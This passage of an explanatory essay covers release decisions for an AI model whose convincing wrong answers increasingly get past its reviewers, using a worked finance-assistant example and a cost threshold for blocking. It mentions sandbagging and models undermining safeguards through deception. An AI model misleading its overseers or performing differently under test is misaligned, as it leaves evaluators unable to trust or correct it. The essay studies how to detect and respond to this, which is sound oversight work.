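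None of these rules is aimed at a model whose wrong answers increasingly get past its own reviewers. The closest match is in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lists two relevant topics for further research. One is "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, including through deception. Both topics cover a model's tendency to do these things as well as its ability. But a model that has drifted toward convincing answers may do neither. The finance assistant, for example, performs the same way in tests as in use, but its reviewers miss more of its errors.

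### What each mistake costs

An evaluator can err by blocking a version that would have helped people or by releasing one that misleads them. A company that blocked every upgrade whose false approval had risen would leave its users with worse advice, even though blocking feels safer. In the finance example, users who stay with the old version get 90 fewer correct approved answers and 20 more wrong ones for every 1,000 answers.

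Releasing a version that misleads its reviewers does harm that builds up, because the company will probably use the same reviewers to train and judge the next one. Suppose the next version is still correct 80 per cent of the time, but its false approval rises from 50 to 65 per cent. The reviewers now approve 85 per cent of its answers. The company sees approval rise from 75 to 82 to 85 per cent and assumes steady progress. Meanwhile, the number of approved errors has gone from 120 to 100 to 130, and the reviewers can't warn the company about these errors because they approved them.

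If B is the cost of blocking a good version and M the cost of releasing a misleading one, an evaluator who wants the lowest expected cost should block the release when the probability that it is misleading is greater than

$$\frac{B}{B + M}.$$

If M is nine times B, this threshold is 10 per cent. Nobody can calculate M or B precisely, but even a rough ratio shows that the evaluator can hold a model back without being sure that it misleads people. Being able to withdraw a version quickly makes M smaller, provided somebody notices the problem.

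Conventional statistical tests guard more against false alarms than against missed changes. A test with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power wrongly reports a change one time in 20 when there is none, but misses a real ten-point rise one time in five. Those odds suit a scientist wary of announcing a false discovery better than a company deciding on a release. An evaluator who collects about 420 wrong answers per model instead of 385 can set the chance of each error at 10 per cent.

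Some companies add safeguards when they can't show that a model is safe without them. Google does this if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, and OpenAI has done the same with some of its thresholds. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous model, but only for risks that have a threshold, and it also leads to more unnecessary safeguards. Google openly weighs this drawback in its approach to manipulation. It recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than a cyberattack and thinks society can defend itself.

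A company also has options other than blocking a version or releasing it unchanged. With the finance assistant, it could release the new version for its better advice but keep the reviewers' approvals out of the next version's training reward. It would also need to set aside enough new questions with known answers to measure false approval again.
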